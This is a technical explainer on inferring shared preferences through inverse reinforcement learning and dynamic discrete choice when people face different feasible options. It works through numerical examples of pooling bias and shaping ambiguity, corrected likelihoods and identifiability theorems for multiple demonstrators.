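# Inferring shared preferences from people who face different feasible options

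## Background: rewards, feasible sets and differences between people

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer what someone values from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, starts with a reward (a score for every action in every situation) and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse problem starts with behaviour, such as the routes drivers take or the food a household buys, and searches for a reward that would explain it. The people or machines whose behaviour supplies the data are called demonstrators.

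People's behaviour also depends on their options. A commuter who drives every day may like driving, or may live where no train runs, and the record of her trips looks the same either way. The problem is worse with many demonstrators, because each has her own feasible set, the set of options open to her. An analyst who assumes these sets are all the same (naive pooling) can learn the wrong values. But the differences can also help when people share the same tastes, because fewer rewards can explain behaviour across several feasible sets than within one.

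### From reward to behaviour

Inferring preferences requires a model of how a reward leads to behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the model that economists and computer scientists share, the Markov decision process. It has states $s$ (where the person is, what she has in the fridge), a set $A(s)$ of feasible actions in each state, and dynamics $p(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It also has a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward one step ahead counts for nine tenths of the same reward now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of each action in each state, and a long enough record of behaviour reveals it.

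A perfect maximiser would take the single best action every time. Real people vary, and perfect maximisers are poor material for inference anyway: a reward that is the same for everything makes every action optimal, so it "explains" any behaviour at all. The usual model is therefore soft-optimal choice, in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{b\in A(s)}\exp\big(Q(s,b)/\lambda\big)}$$

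$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_{b\in A(s)}\exp\big(Q(s,b)/\lambda\big)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ plus the discounted value of what follows, and $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ before choosing an action. $\lambda$ sets how noisy the choice is. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1, and as $\lambda$ grows, all actions become close to equally likely. At $\lambda=1$, an action whose $Q$ is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. In a one-off choice nothing follows, so $Q$ is just the utility of the option, and the formula is the logit model used in economics.

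Dividing the probabilities of two actions in the same state gives

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b).$$

Behaviour reveals only differences in $Q$ between actions that are feasible in the same state, and most of the difficulties in the field come from this limit.

### The same problem in economics

According to Rawat and Rust, economists began studying this problem in the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, more than a decade before the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. In the economists' model, a person adds to each action's value a passing shock that she can see and the analyst cannot, and always chooses the action with the highest total. If the shocks follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, her choices follow the formula above exactly. In the machine-learning model, she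 earns a bonus for being unpredictable, in proportion to the entropy of her policy. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone should care about entropy for its own sake. Both models give the same choice probabilities, so records of choices cannot be used to tell which is correct, and a result proved in one literature usually carries over to the other.

Economists mostly want to predict behaviour under a policy nobody has tried. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), one of the survey's examples, estimated the preferences of Danish car owners under a very high tax on new cars and then computed what the same people would do under lower ones. They needed to estimate preferences because the tax changes what people can afford, and only what people want, not how they behaved in the past, carries over to the new situation. Computer scientists mostly want a reward with which to train a machine. For example,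 one team inferred drivers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve route recommendations by 16 to 24 percent.

### Budget, access and ability

Three kinds of difference between people recur in this subject, and each enters the model at its own place.

Access is the simplest, since an unavailable option is just left out of $A(s)$. *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2020) mentions commuters in the San Francisco Bay Area, who could choose between car and bus before the BART rail system was built. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone values the train at 2, the car at 1 and the bus at 0, with $\lambda=1$. Commuters with all three options take the train 67 percent of the time, the car 24 percent and the bus 9 percent. Without the train, commuters with the same tastes take the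 car 73 percent of the time and the bus 27 percent. The odds of car against bus are 2.7 to 1 in both groups, so either group's choices reveal how much people prefer the car to the bus, but the choices of commuters without the train reveal nothing about how much they value it.

A budget is a cap on total cost, and it ties together choices made at different moments. One way to write it down is to make the money left, $m$, part of the state. If action $a$ costs $c(a)$, then

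$$A(s,m)=\{a : c(a)\le m\},\qquad m'=m-c(a).$$

A shopper with 20 dollars who puts a 12-dollar chicken in her basket has 8 dollars left, so a 15-dollar steak is no longer in her feasible set. If the state includes the money left, a rich and a poor shopper with the same tastes follow the same policy and differ only in their starting state. The budget also matters while she can still afford either item, because buying the chicken rules out the steak, and $Q$ includes that loss. An analyst who only removes unaffordable items from her options therefore has not yet corrected for her budget.

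Differences in ability are differences in the dynamics. Suppose two cooks can each make an omelette, which always works, or try a soufflé. Both value a successful soufflé at 3, an omelette at 1.5 and a collapsed soufflé at 0. The skilled cook's soufflé succeeds nine times in ten, and the unskilled cook's three times in ten. Leaving out discounting, an attempt is worth 2.7 to the skilled cook and 0.9 to the unskilled one. With $\lambda=1$, the skilled cook tries it 77 percent of the time and the unskilled cook 35 percent. Both have the same actions available, but the unskilled cook has no course of action that makes a successful soufflé likely, and in that sense her feasible set is smaller. Rawat and Rust cite a more extreme case from robotics, in which a simulated four-legged "ant" has to move with two of its legs disabled, which changes its dynamics but not its goal.

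In the cooking example, the reward has to attach to the dish on the table, which is a state, and not to the attempt. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a reward that depends on the outcome can always be averaged into one that depends only on the state and action, and for a single demonstrator this is harmless. But with two cooks, the averages are 2.7 and 0.9, so people with identical tastes would appear to have different tastes.

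### What one demonstrator leaves open

Even if the analyst knows one demonstrator's exact policy, dynamics, discount factor and $\lambda$, he still cannot determine the reward. A case with two states shows why.

A woman moves between home and town. In each place she can stay or go to the other, and both actions always work. Let $\gamma=\tfrac12$ and $\lambda=1$, and suppose she is equally likely to stay or go, wherever she is. At least two rewards fit this behaviour equally well. The most obvious is a reward of 0 for everything, which would mean that she is indifferent.

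| State and action | Flat reward | Town-favouring reward |
|---|---|---|
| At home, stay | 0 | 0 |
| At home, go to town | 0 | −1 |
| In town, stay | 0 | 1 |
| In town, go home | 0 | 2 |

Under the town-favouring reward, being in town is worth 2 more than being at home, and this difference counts half as much one step ahead. The values below leave out an amount common to all actions. From home, staying is worth 0 and going to town is worth $-1+\tfrac12\cdot 2=0$. In town, staying is worth $1+\tfrac12\cdot 2=2$ and going home is worth 2. The two actions tie in both places, so a woman who likes town and dislikes the journey there behaves exactly like a woman who cares about neither.

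The step from one column to the other is an instance of potential shaping. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and set

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s').$$

Here $\Phi$ is 0 at home and 2 in town. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains why this change to the reward never shows in behavior. It shifts the scores of all the actions in a state by the same amount, and the soft-optimal formula depends only on the differences between those scores. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) describes the same change as raising the reward in the current period and lowering it in the next.

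Cao and colleagues proved that for any policy in which every action has some chance, and any values $v(s)$ one cares to write down, exactly one reward produces both:

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

The policy therefore puts no limit on how good it is to be in each state. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so behaviour supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves $n$ free, one per state. The example has four rewards and two observed probabilities, which leaves two free numbers. Raising $\Phi$ equally in both places only adds a constant to every reward, which never affects a choice. The free number that matters is how much better it is to be in town, and watching this one woman for longer will not reveal it.

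*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with showing in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity in the inferred reward when the dynamics and discounting are known. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions. It adds, as one would expect, that the demonstrator's behavior also doesn't determine rewards for things that never happen under her policy, including taking an option that is unavailable to her.

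To single out one reward, analysts often fix the reward of one action in every state, for instance by setting "stay" to 0, or assume that the reward depends only on the state. Either assumption selects the flat reward in the example, regardless of how the woman feels about town. Rawat and Rust call fixing an action's reward "far from innocuous", because a wrong value still fits the observed behaviour perfectly and gives wrong predictions only when circumstances change.

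Now suppose that the bus to town fails to turn up half the time, which leaves her at home. When we solve the equations again, a woman with the flat reward still sets out 50 percent of the time. A woman with the town-favouring reward sets out only about 39 percent of the time, because she bears the cost of the journey even when she doesn't reach town. Observing a second demonstrator with the same tastes but a worse bus would therefore let us tell the two rewards apart. Rolland and colleagues express "different enough" as a rank condition on the demonstrators' dynamics and discount factors.

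### Recorded and hidden feasible sets

All of this took for granted that the analyst knows who could do what. Many data sets do not contain that. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, list cases where somebody could have written the feasible set down and nobody did: a file shows which college a student attends but not which ones admitted her, or which hospital treated a patient but not which ones the doctor offered. Some limits are harder still to observe. A household choosing car insurance may pass over low deductibles because its budget will not stretch to them, or high ones because it has no cash to pay them after a crash. (Economists usually say "choice set" for what a person can choose from, and Barseghyan and colleagues use "feasible set" for the full list of alternatives. Here it always means one person's own options.)

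Failing to notice an option can have the same effect as not having access to it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she never noticed the cheap ones. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. When a robot learns from demonstrations, it always has to assume what the alternatives were, and it may include actions the person can't perform.

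Recorded and hidden feasible sets pose different problems. If the analyst knows that a commuter has no train available, the fact that she never takes one is no evidence about whether she likes trains. If he does not know, he cannot tell from her trips whether she has no train or detests it, because a very low reward pushes the probability of an action towards zero, just as removing the action does. Barseghyan and colleagues note that in the extreme case of a person with only one option, the choice reveals nothing about preference.

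### The shared-tastes assumption

The two cooks had the same tastes because the example said so. Theorems on several demonstrators usually start in the same way: everyone has one reward, and people differ only in their feasible sets. Rolland and colleagues assume experts who act under different dynamics, or with different discount factors, and who are all soft-optimal for a common reward. (Patience counts as part of the situation in this mathematics, though most people would call it a preference.)

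The shared reward is an assumption about people, and their behaviour can test it only in some cases. If two demonstrators have the same options, dynamics, patience and noise but choose at different rates, they do not share a reward. But when two people face one-off menus with at most one option in common, their choices can never contradict the assumption, because a single set of utilities will always fit both.

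A weaker assumption lets tastes vary as long as they are unrelated to what each person can choose. Crawford and colleagues call an assumption of this kind "ubiquitous in empirical work". It can also fail, for example when someone who dislikes trains buys a house far from any station, so that her lack of access results from her taste. In an example from *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021), people who prefer cats and people who prefer dogs receive the menu "cat, dog, fish" at different rates. The split between cats and dogs therefore changes when fish are on offer, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The paper also presents evidence of the effect in two data sets on transport choices. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) lists hidden liquidity constraints among the traits that may affect both what people prefer and what is available to them. Barseghyan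 and colleagues drop the assumption and allow tastes and options to be related in any way, even after accounting for recorded traits. The data then generally narrow the preferences to a range of values rather than a single one.

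## How naive pooling biases the learned reward: a calculation

Barseghyan and colleagues note that when nobody has recorded people's feasible sets, analysts most commonly assume that everyone chose from the same list, often without saying so. According to Crawford and colleagues, that list might contain every product above some market share. The resulting bias depends on how many people lack an option and how much they would have liked it, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

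In a town, people travel by train, bus or on foot. Everyone values the train at 2, the bus at 1 and walking at 0, and everyone chooses by the logit formula with $\lambda=1$. Half of them have no access to the train. The formula gives the train a weight of $e^2=7.39$, the bus $e^1=2.72$ and walking $e^0=1$, so someone with all three options takes the train with probability $7.39/11.11$, or 66.5 percent. The other shares follow in the same way.

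| Share of trips (percent) | Train | Bus | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a train | 66.5 | 24.5 | 9.0 |
| People without a train | none | 73.1 | 26.9 |
| Everyone pooled | 33.3 | 48.8 | 17.9 |

An analyst who pools naively uses only the bottom row and assumes that everyone could have taken the train. He estimates the train's reward relative to the bus as the log of the ratio of their shares, $\log(33.3/48.8)=-0.38$, when the true difference is $+1$. He therefore concludes that people prefer the bus, although everyone in the town prefers the train.

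His model also fits perfectly. Two utility differences can reproduce any three shares that add up to 100 percent, so checking the fit on the pooled data will not reveal the error. When the town asks what would happen if it extended the railway to everyone, his model will predict that the train's share stays at 33 percent, because it already assumes that everyone can take the train. The share would actually double to 67 percent.

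### The size of the bias

Let $q$ be the share of people without a train, and let $T$ and $B$ be the shares of train and bus trips among people who have one. The pooled train share is $(1-q)T$. Without the train, the logit formula keeps the remaining options in the same proportions, so people who lack it take the bus with probability $B_0=B/(1-T)$, and the pooled bus share is $(1-q)B+qB_0$. Dividing the train share by the bus share and taking logs gives the naive estimate:

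$$\hat u_{\text{train}}-\hat u_{\text{bus}}=(u_{\text{train}}-u_{\text{bus}})+\log(1-q)-\log\!\Big(1+q\,\frac{T}{1-T}\Big)$$

The term $\log(1-q)$ comes from the train trips that people without a train never make, and the last term comes from the bus trips they make instead. With $q=0.5$ and $T=0.665$, the two terms happen to lower the estimate by the same amount, 0.69 each, and together they take it from 1 to $-0.38$.

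Both corrections are negative whenever anyone lacks the train, so an option that some people lack always looks worse than it is. The underestimate is largest when people like the option most, because $T/(1-T)$ grows quickly as $T$ approaches 1. If everyone had the train but half the town couldn't walk, the estimate for walking would be only 0.74 too low, since few people would have walked anyway. Crawford and colleagues likewise conclude that logit estimates in general are likely to be further off when people would have been more likely to choose the products that the analyst wrongly added to their lists.

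| People without a train | Pooled train share | Pooled bus share | Estimated lead of train over bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 24.5% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 59.9% | 29.3% | 0.71 |
| 25% | 49.9% | 36.6% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 48.8% | −0.38 |
| 75% | 16.6% | 60.9% | −1.30 |

The order reverses where the two pooled shares are equal, which happens at

$$q^*=\frac{T-B}{T-B+B_0}=\frac{0.421}{0.421+0.731}\approx 0.37.$$

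So the learned reward ranks the train below the bus once 37 percent of people lack the train, and below walking too once 68 percent do. These thresholds are fairly high because people in this town like the train much more than the bus. If they valued the train at 1.1 instead of 2, it would fall below the bus when only about 5.5 percent of people lacked it.

### How the error spreads

The pooled data still give the right comparison between the bus and walking. The log of 48.8/17.9 is 1, which is the true difference in their utilities. Both groups have both options and choose the bus over walking at the same odds, 2.72 to 1, so pooling the groups doesn't change the odds. The same holds for any two options that are always available together, as long as people share tastes and the model gives each option its own utility.

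Inverse reinforcement learning seldom fits a separate utility for each option, because there are usually far too many situations and actions. Instead, the analyst describes them by a few features and fits a weight to each feature. Suppose the analyst describes the three ways of travelling by their speed, 2 for the train, 1 for the bus and 0 for walking, and fits one weight $w$, so that utility is $w$ times speed. The true weight is 1.

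The best-fitting weight makes the average speed in the model equal the average speed in the data, which is $2(0.333)+0.488=1.153$. If the model gives everyone all three options, this means

$$\frac{2e^{2w}+e^{w}}{e^{2w}+e^{w}+1}=1.153.$$

Substituting $z=e^w$ turns the equation into a quadratic, $0.847z^2-0.153z-1.153=0$, whose positive root is $z=1.26$. The estimated weight is therefore $\log 1.26$, or about 0.23, so the analyst concludes that people care about speed less than a quarter as much as they actually do.

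Now the comparison between bus and walking is wrong too. The fitted odds are 1.26 to 1 instead of 2.72 to 1, and the model predicts that 56 percent of people without a train will take the bus, when 73 percent do. The train still ranks first, but only because any positive weight on speed puts it there. But the misfit is now visible in the pooled shares. The model predicts 41 percent for the train, 33 percent for the bus and 26 percent for walking, while the actual shares are 33, 49 and 18 percent. An analyst who noticed this might still blame the choice of features.

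Crawford and colleagues measured this kind of error on simulated shoppers. A thousand shoppers each made ten choices among up to five products, and the true weight on one product attribute was 2. When every shopper had all five products, the estimated weight was off by less than 0.01. When a tenth of the shoppers had only four products, chosen at random, the estimate was 0.22 too low, and when half of them did, it was 0.72 too low. With 30 percent of shoppers limited to two products, it was 1.14 too low, more than half the true value. The model also gave each product its own constant. These constants would have absorbed the error in the commuting example, but they didn't here because the attribute changed from one choice to the next, which changed how much each shopper lost by not having a product.

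Letting tastes vary from person to person did not solve the problem either. With a tenth of the shoppers constrained, a model that did this got the average weight nearly right, but it also estimated a standard deviation of about 0.5 in tastes that were in fact identical. Lack of access looks like dislike in the choice data, so a model that lets tastes vary but assumes everyone has the same options will represent differences in access as differences in taste.

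### What a single trip reveals

The error is easier to see in a single trip. Suppose a robot assumes that a commuter either likes speed ($w=1$) or likes going slowly ($w=-1$). No train is available to her, and she takes the bus. What the robot should infer from this depends on which options it assumes she had.

| Options the robot assumes | Chance of the bus if she likes speed | Chance of the bus if she likes slowness |
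|---|---|---|
| Bus, walking (correct) | 73% | 27% |
| Train, bus, walking | 24% | 24% |
| Train, bus | 27% | 73% |

With the correct options, the trip is 2.7 to 1 evidence that she likes speed. If the robot adds the train to her options, the trip is no evidence either way, because the bus becomes the middle option. If it also leaves out walking, the trip becomes 2.7 to 1 evidence against her liking speed.

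Freedman and colleagues sort such mistakes by whether the robot's list is too short, too long or partly both, and by whether the person had the best option. The most damaging case is in the last row, where the robot's list includes a better option that she lacked and leaves out worse ones that she had. Her choice can then look like the worst one available, and the robot learns the opposite of the truth. They suggest erring towards a long list, since a list that contains everything she could have done includes the worse options.

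Freedman and colleagues asked how badly a robot behaves after seeing one demonstration, so their result only seems to contradict economists' warning against adding unavailable options. A long list of options protects the robot from the worst misreading, but its estimate can still settle on a wrong value as data accumulate. They also proved that mistakes about the list do no harm on average under certain conditions, one of which is that the person would choose the same thing from the true list and the assumed one. A commuter who takes the bus only because she has no train does not meet that condition.

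### Sequential behaviour

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning extends the same calculation to behaviour over time. As Rawat and Rust describe it, the method adds up the features along each demonstrator's path, with later steps discounted, and averages these totals over all demonstrators. It then looks for the policy with the highest entropy (the least predictable one) whose expected totals equal that average. The solution is a soft-optimal policy for a reward that is a weighted sum of the features. The algorithm finds the weights by repeating three steps: compute the soft-optimal policy for the current weights, compute the feature totals it would produce, and move the weights in proportion to the gap,

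$$\text{observed feature totals}-\text{feature totals under the model}.$$

It stops when the gap is zero. This gap is also the gradient of the log-likelihood, so maximum entropy and maximum likelihood give the same answer. The equation for average speed above sets this gap to zero for a single decision.

To make the trip sequential, suppose that a commuter first decides at home whether to walk to work or go to the interchange, where everyone can catch a bus and half the town can also catch a train. Only the way she finally travels earns a reward, and there is no discounting. For someone with a train, being at the interchange is worth $\log(e^2+e^1)=2.31$, and she goes there 91 percent of the time. For someone without one, it is worth 1, and she goes there 73 percent of the time. The overall shares of train, bus and walking are the same as before, and so is the average speed, so a method that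 treats the train as available to everyone again finds a weight of 0.23.

The two groups behave differently at home, even though they have the same two actions there. A missing option lowers the value of every state that leads to it, so each situation needs its own values as well as its own list of actions. If an analyst removed the train from the actions at the interchange for people who lack it, but still used one value of the interchange for everyone, he would expect people without a train to set out for the interchange as often as everyone else. He would then have to explain the shortfall by something they dislike there.

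A larger sample does not correct the bias. With a random sample of 1,000 people making one trip each, the naive estimate of the weight on speed has a standard error of about 0.03. With 100,000 people, the standard error falls to about 0.003 but the estimate is still 0.23, so the analyst becomes more confident in the wrong number.

### The correct likelihood

The remedy is to compare each person's choice only with what she could have chosen. If person $i$ has feasible set $A_i$ and chooses $a_i$, the likelihood of the pooled data is

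$$L(u)=\prod_i \frac{\exp\big(u(a_i)\big)}{\sum_{b\in A_i}\exp\big(u(b)\big)}.$$

The utilities are the same for everyone, and only the sum in the denominator differs. Crawford and colleagues describe the same correction as dividing the naive probability by the chance that a person would have picked something she actually has. A commuter with all three options would take the bus 24.5 percent of the time and either take the bus or walk 33.5 percent of the time, so commuters without a train take the bus $24.5/33.5$, or 73 percent, of the time.

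With one weight on speed, the best fit still makes the model's average speed equal the average in the data, but the model now calculates its average separately for each group. At the true weight of 1, the expected speed is 1.575 for people with a train and 0.731 for people without one. The average of the two is 1.153, which matches the observed average. No other weight gives this match, because raising the weight raises the expected speed in both groups. If each option has its own utility instead, maximizing the likelihood again recovers the true values. The choices of people with a train show how the train compares with the bus, and everyone's choices help show how the bus compares with walking.

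For sequential behaviour, the analyst replaces the common policy with one for each person:

$$L(\theta)=\prod_i\prod_t \pi_\theta^{(i)}(a_{it}\mid s_{it}).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the shared reward weights, and $\pi_\theta^{(i)}$ is the soft-optimal policy for those weights under person $i$'s own actions and dynamics. Correcting the likelihood this way takes more computing time, because the analyst has to solve the decision problem once for each distinct situation. People who differ only in budget can share one solution if the state includes their remaining money. The correction removes the bias from pooling, but not the ambiguity from potential shaping.

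All of this requires a record of who had which options. When in doubt about the options, an analyst cannot in general safely use a shorter list, even in the logit model. Guevara (2022) showed this in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, correcting Crawford and colleagues' claim that any subset of the true feasible set would do in that model. The economist Daniel McFadden had proved in 1978 that an analyst can work with a subset if he adds to each option's utility the log of the probability that he would have drawn the same subset had the person chosen that option. These corrections cancel only when the probabilities are equal, for example when he takes the chosen option and adds a few others at random.

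Estimation from a subset of each person's options can fail badly, even if the subset never includes an option the person lacks. In the commuter example, suppose the analyst knows that everyone can walk or take the bus, but lists the train for someone only if he saw her take it, and he sees each person make one trip. Every list that includes the train then belongs to someone who took it, so raising the train's utility always improves the fit, and the estimate goes to infinity. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, acknowledged the mistake in their estimator and fixed it by requiring the subsets to treat their members symmetrically.

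### Dropping the people who lack an option

If tastes are shared, a simpler remedy than rewriting the likelihood is to drop everyone without access to a train and fit the model to the rest. The remaining people choose train, bus and walking 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent of the time, and the logs of the ratios between these shares give the true differences in reward. This also avoids computing a separate policy for each situation.

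Dropping the people without a train makes the estimates less precise, and the loss can be larger than the share of people dropped suggests. Of every 100 trips in the pooled data, 67 are by bus or on foot, and 50 of those come from people without a train. People who have a train seldom travel any other way, so their trips provide little evidence on how the bus compares with walking. Dropping half the people therefore removes three quarters of the evidence on that comparison and doubles its standard error. The standard error of the single weight on speed rises by only about a fifth. The remedy also fails when everyone lacks at least one option, because it would drop everyone.

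Losing precision is tolerable with a large data set. The more serious objection is that people without a train may want different things from people with one. Suppose they are keen walkers who value walking at 1 and the bus at 0. After excluding them, the analyst finds that people prefer the bus to walking by 1, and predicts that 73 percent of trips in the districts without a railway will be by bus. The real figure is 27 percent. If the town uses this model to choose between new buses and better footpaths for those districts, it will base the decision on the preferences of people who live elsewhere.

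Keeping everyone in the data and using the correct likelihood does not help if the model still has one reward for all. It would then put walking 0.47 above the bus, which is true of neither group. But because the data include the keen walkers' choices, an analyst can compare the odds of bus against walking in the two groups, see that they differ, and fit the groups separately. The keen walkers' trips will not show how they value the train, so an analyst who assumes they value it as other people do should say so.

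According to *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, pooling is harmless in this respect if the menus people receive do not depend on who they are, or if everyone has the same preferences. Under either condition, the observed choices from a given menu match the population's average preferences. If neither holds, they may not. In the paper's example of cat and dog people, three quarters prefer dogs, and each kind picks its favourite three times in four. Dogs would therefore get five eighths of the choices if everyone received the same menu. But dog people see fish on the menu more often, so dogs get 70 percent of the choices among people who saw fish and 50 percent among those who did not.

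One of the paper's remedies is to keep only the people who saw the full menu and reweight them. Cat people see fish one time in four and dog people three times in four, so each cat person who saw fish gets a weight of 4 and each dog person who saw fish gets a weight of 4/3. The weighted share choosing a dog is then the correct 5/8. This requires recorded traits that predict who sees which menu. The analyst can instead include the traits in the utility function, which works if they capture how preferences differ. Reweighting also requires that some people of every kind saw the full menu. If the keen walkers all live far from the railway, for example, the sample contains no keen walkers to reweight.

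## Theorems on recovering a reward when each person's situation is known

Using the correct likelihood does not remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. In the example of home and town, removing it required a second woman with the same tastes and a worse bus. Cao and colleagues, and a year later Rolland and colleagues, worked out exactly when a second demonstrator is enough, assuming the analyst knows $\lambda$ and each person's dynamics and discount factor.

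### Two demonstrators with one reward

The derivation starts from the formula for one demonstrator, in which her policy and a list of values, one for each state, together give exactly one reward. Write $P^i_a$ for the matrix of person $i$'s transition probabilities under action $a$, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. Write $v^i$ for the list of values that person $i$ attaches to the states, and $I$ for the identity matrix. If persons 1 and 2 share a reward, the formula holds for both of them:

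$$r(\cdot,a)=\lambda\log\pi^1(a\mid\cdot)+(I-\gamma_1P^1_a)\,v^1=\lambda\log\pi^2(a\mid\cdot)+(I-\gamma_2P^2_a)\,v^2$$

Subtracting one expression from the other removes the reward:

$$(I-\gamma_1P^1_a)\,v^1-(I-\gamma_2P^2_a)\,v^2=\lambda\log\frac{\pi^2(a\mid\cdot)}{\pi^1(a\mid\cdot)}$$

The analyst observes all the behaviour on the right-hand side and knows everything on the left except the values. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, he has $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns. If he can solve them for $v^1$, he can substitute it into the formula to get the reward.

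He can never solve them completely. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises all of person 1's values by $c/(1-\gamma_1)$ and all of person 2's by $c/(1-\gamma_2)$, and neither of them behaves any differently. The best he can hope for is that nothing else is free, which means that $2n-1$ of the equations are independent:

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1$$

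(The minus sign is omitted because flipping the sign of a column doesn't change the rank.) Rolland and colleagues proved that the two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this condition holds. If the rank is lower, the analyst can add to $v^1$ some list of numbers that are not all equal and still satisfy every equation. The reward then changes by more than a constant, but both people behave as before.

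Cao and colleagues had already proved that two demonstrators are enough under a condition they call "value-distinguishing", which is equivalent to the rank condition but harder to check. A third version of the condition may be the easiest to picture. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) describe, for each person, the subspace of reward changes that leave that person's behaviour unchanged. The rank condition holds when the two subspaces share only the constants.

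The two women with their buses make a small example, again with $\gamma=\tfrac12$ and $\lambda=1$. The first has a reliable bus and sets out half the time from either place. The second has a bus to town that fails half the time, and she sets out from home 39.3 percent of the time and from town 46.7 percent. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be how much better it is to be in town than at home for each of them. Comparing their log odds of setting out gives one equation at home and one in town:

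$$\tfrac12D_1-\tfrac14D_2=0.435,\qquad \tfrac12D_2-\tfrac12D_1=0.131$$

The solution is $D_1=2.0$ and $D_2=2.26$, and with $D_1=2$ the formula recovers the town-favouring reward. If the second woman had also set out half the time, both differences would have been zero and the formula would have given the flat reward. The four equations have rank three, so the analyst can use the remaining equation to check whether the women share a reward at all. In general, there are $nk-2n+1$ such checks.

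### Missing actions and failing actions

Both papers give every demonstrator the same list of actions, so neither has a theorem on what the condition implies for people who differ in access or ability. This implication can be derived from the same equations in a few lines.

Suppose two people have the same discount factor and the same dynamics, except that the second lacks some actions. The actions she lacks give no equations, because she never chooses whether to take them. For the remaining actions, both people have the same transition probabilities, so making the same change to both people's values cancels out, and all the ambiguity from potential shaping remains. If the first person has every action, the second person's record only makes the estimates more precise, because any reward that explains the first person's behaviour also explains hers.

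When an action is available to a person but fails, she can still try it, and her dynamics differ from other people's. This is true of a student who may apply to a university but has little chance of a place, but not of one who isn't allowed to apply. The first student's decision to apply shows something about how burdensome she finds applying, because it has little effect on anything else.

A corridor with three places in a row shows how much each kind of difference contributes. At each place a person can stay or try to go right, and going right from place 3 leaves her where she is. At places 1 and 2, staying is worth 0 and trying to go right is worth $-1$. At place 3, both actions are worth 2. Again $\gamma=\tfrac12$ and $\lambda=1$. Ada can always move, and solving the soft-optimal equations shows that she goes right 39 percent of the time from place 1 and 65 percent from place 2.

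Bea has the same tastes, but both steps are blocked for her, so she stays where she is when she tries to go right. She therefore only compares a reward of $-1$ for trying with 0 for staying, and she tries 27 percent of the time at both places. Her log odds of trying are $-1$, which is the reward for an attempt relative to staying. A perfect maximiser would never try, so the method would have no finite log odds to use. Ada's log odds at place 1 are $-0.44$. They are 0.56 higher than Bea's only because Ada's step can take her to place 2, and this gap is half of the difference in value between place 2 and place 1. Place 2 is therefore worth 1.12 more to Ada than place 1. The same comparison at place 2 shows that place 3 is worth 3.27 more to her than place 2. With these differences, the formula returns the true rewards up to a constant.

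If only the first step is blocked for Bea, the two women behave identically at place 2, so comparing them there no longer helps identify the reward. Their behaviour now also fits a reward in which place 3 is worth nothing and the second step itself is worth $+1$. We therefore cannot tell from their behaviour whether people want to reach the end of the corridor or just enjoy the last step. If "right" is missing from Bea's options altogether, comparing the women at place 1 doesn't help either.

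| Bea's situation | Rank | Free numbers besides the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot try to go right from place 1 or 2 | 3 | 2 |
| First step blocked | 4 | 1 |
| Both steps blocked | 5 | 0 |

The theorem requires a rank of $2\cdot3-1=5$, so two blocked steps are enough but one is not. A step that fails one time in ten gives the same rank as a completely blocked step, though such a small difference may be of little practical use with finite data.

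The corridor example also shows how many differences in dynamics the analyst needs. "Stay" works the same for both women in every place, so any change to the values that hasn't been ruled out must be the same for both. Each state-action pair in which their dynamics differ then gives at most one equation, and the analyst needs $n-1$ independent equations for $n$ states. With 100 states, he needs at least 99 such pairs. One closed road won't provide that many, but a general difference in ability, such as slower walking, may.

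He also needs to know what people do in every state. Nobody in the corridor moves left, and Bea never leaves her starting place because both steps are blocked, so he needs records that begin at each of the three places. Cao and colleagues note that a single long record is enough to estimate the whole policy only if every state can be reached from every other.

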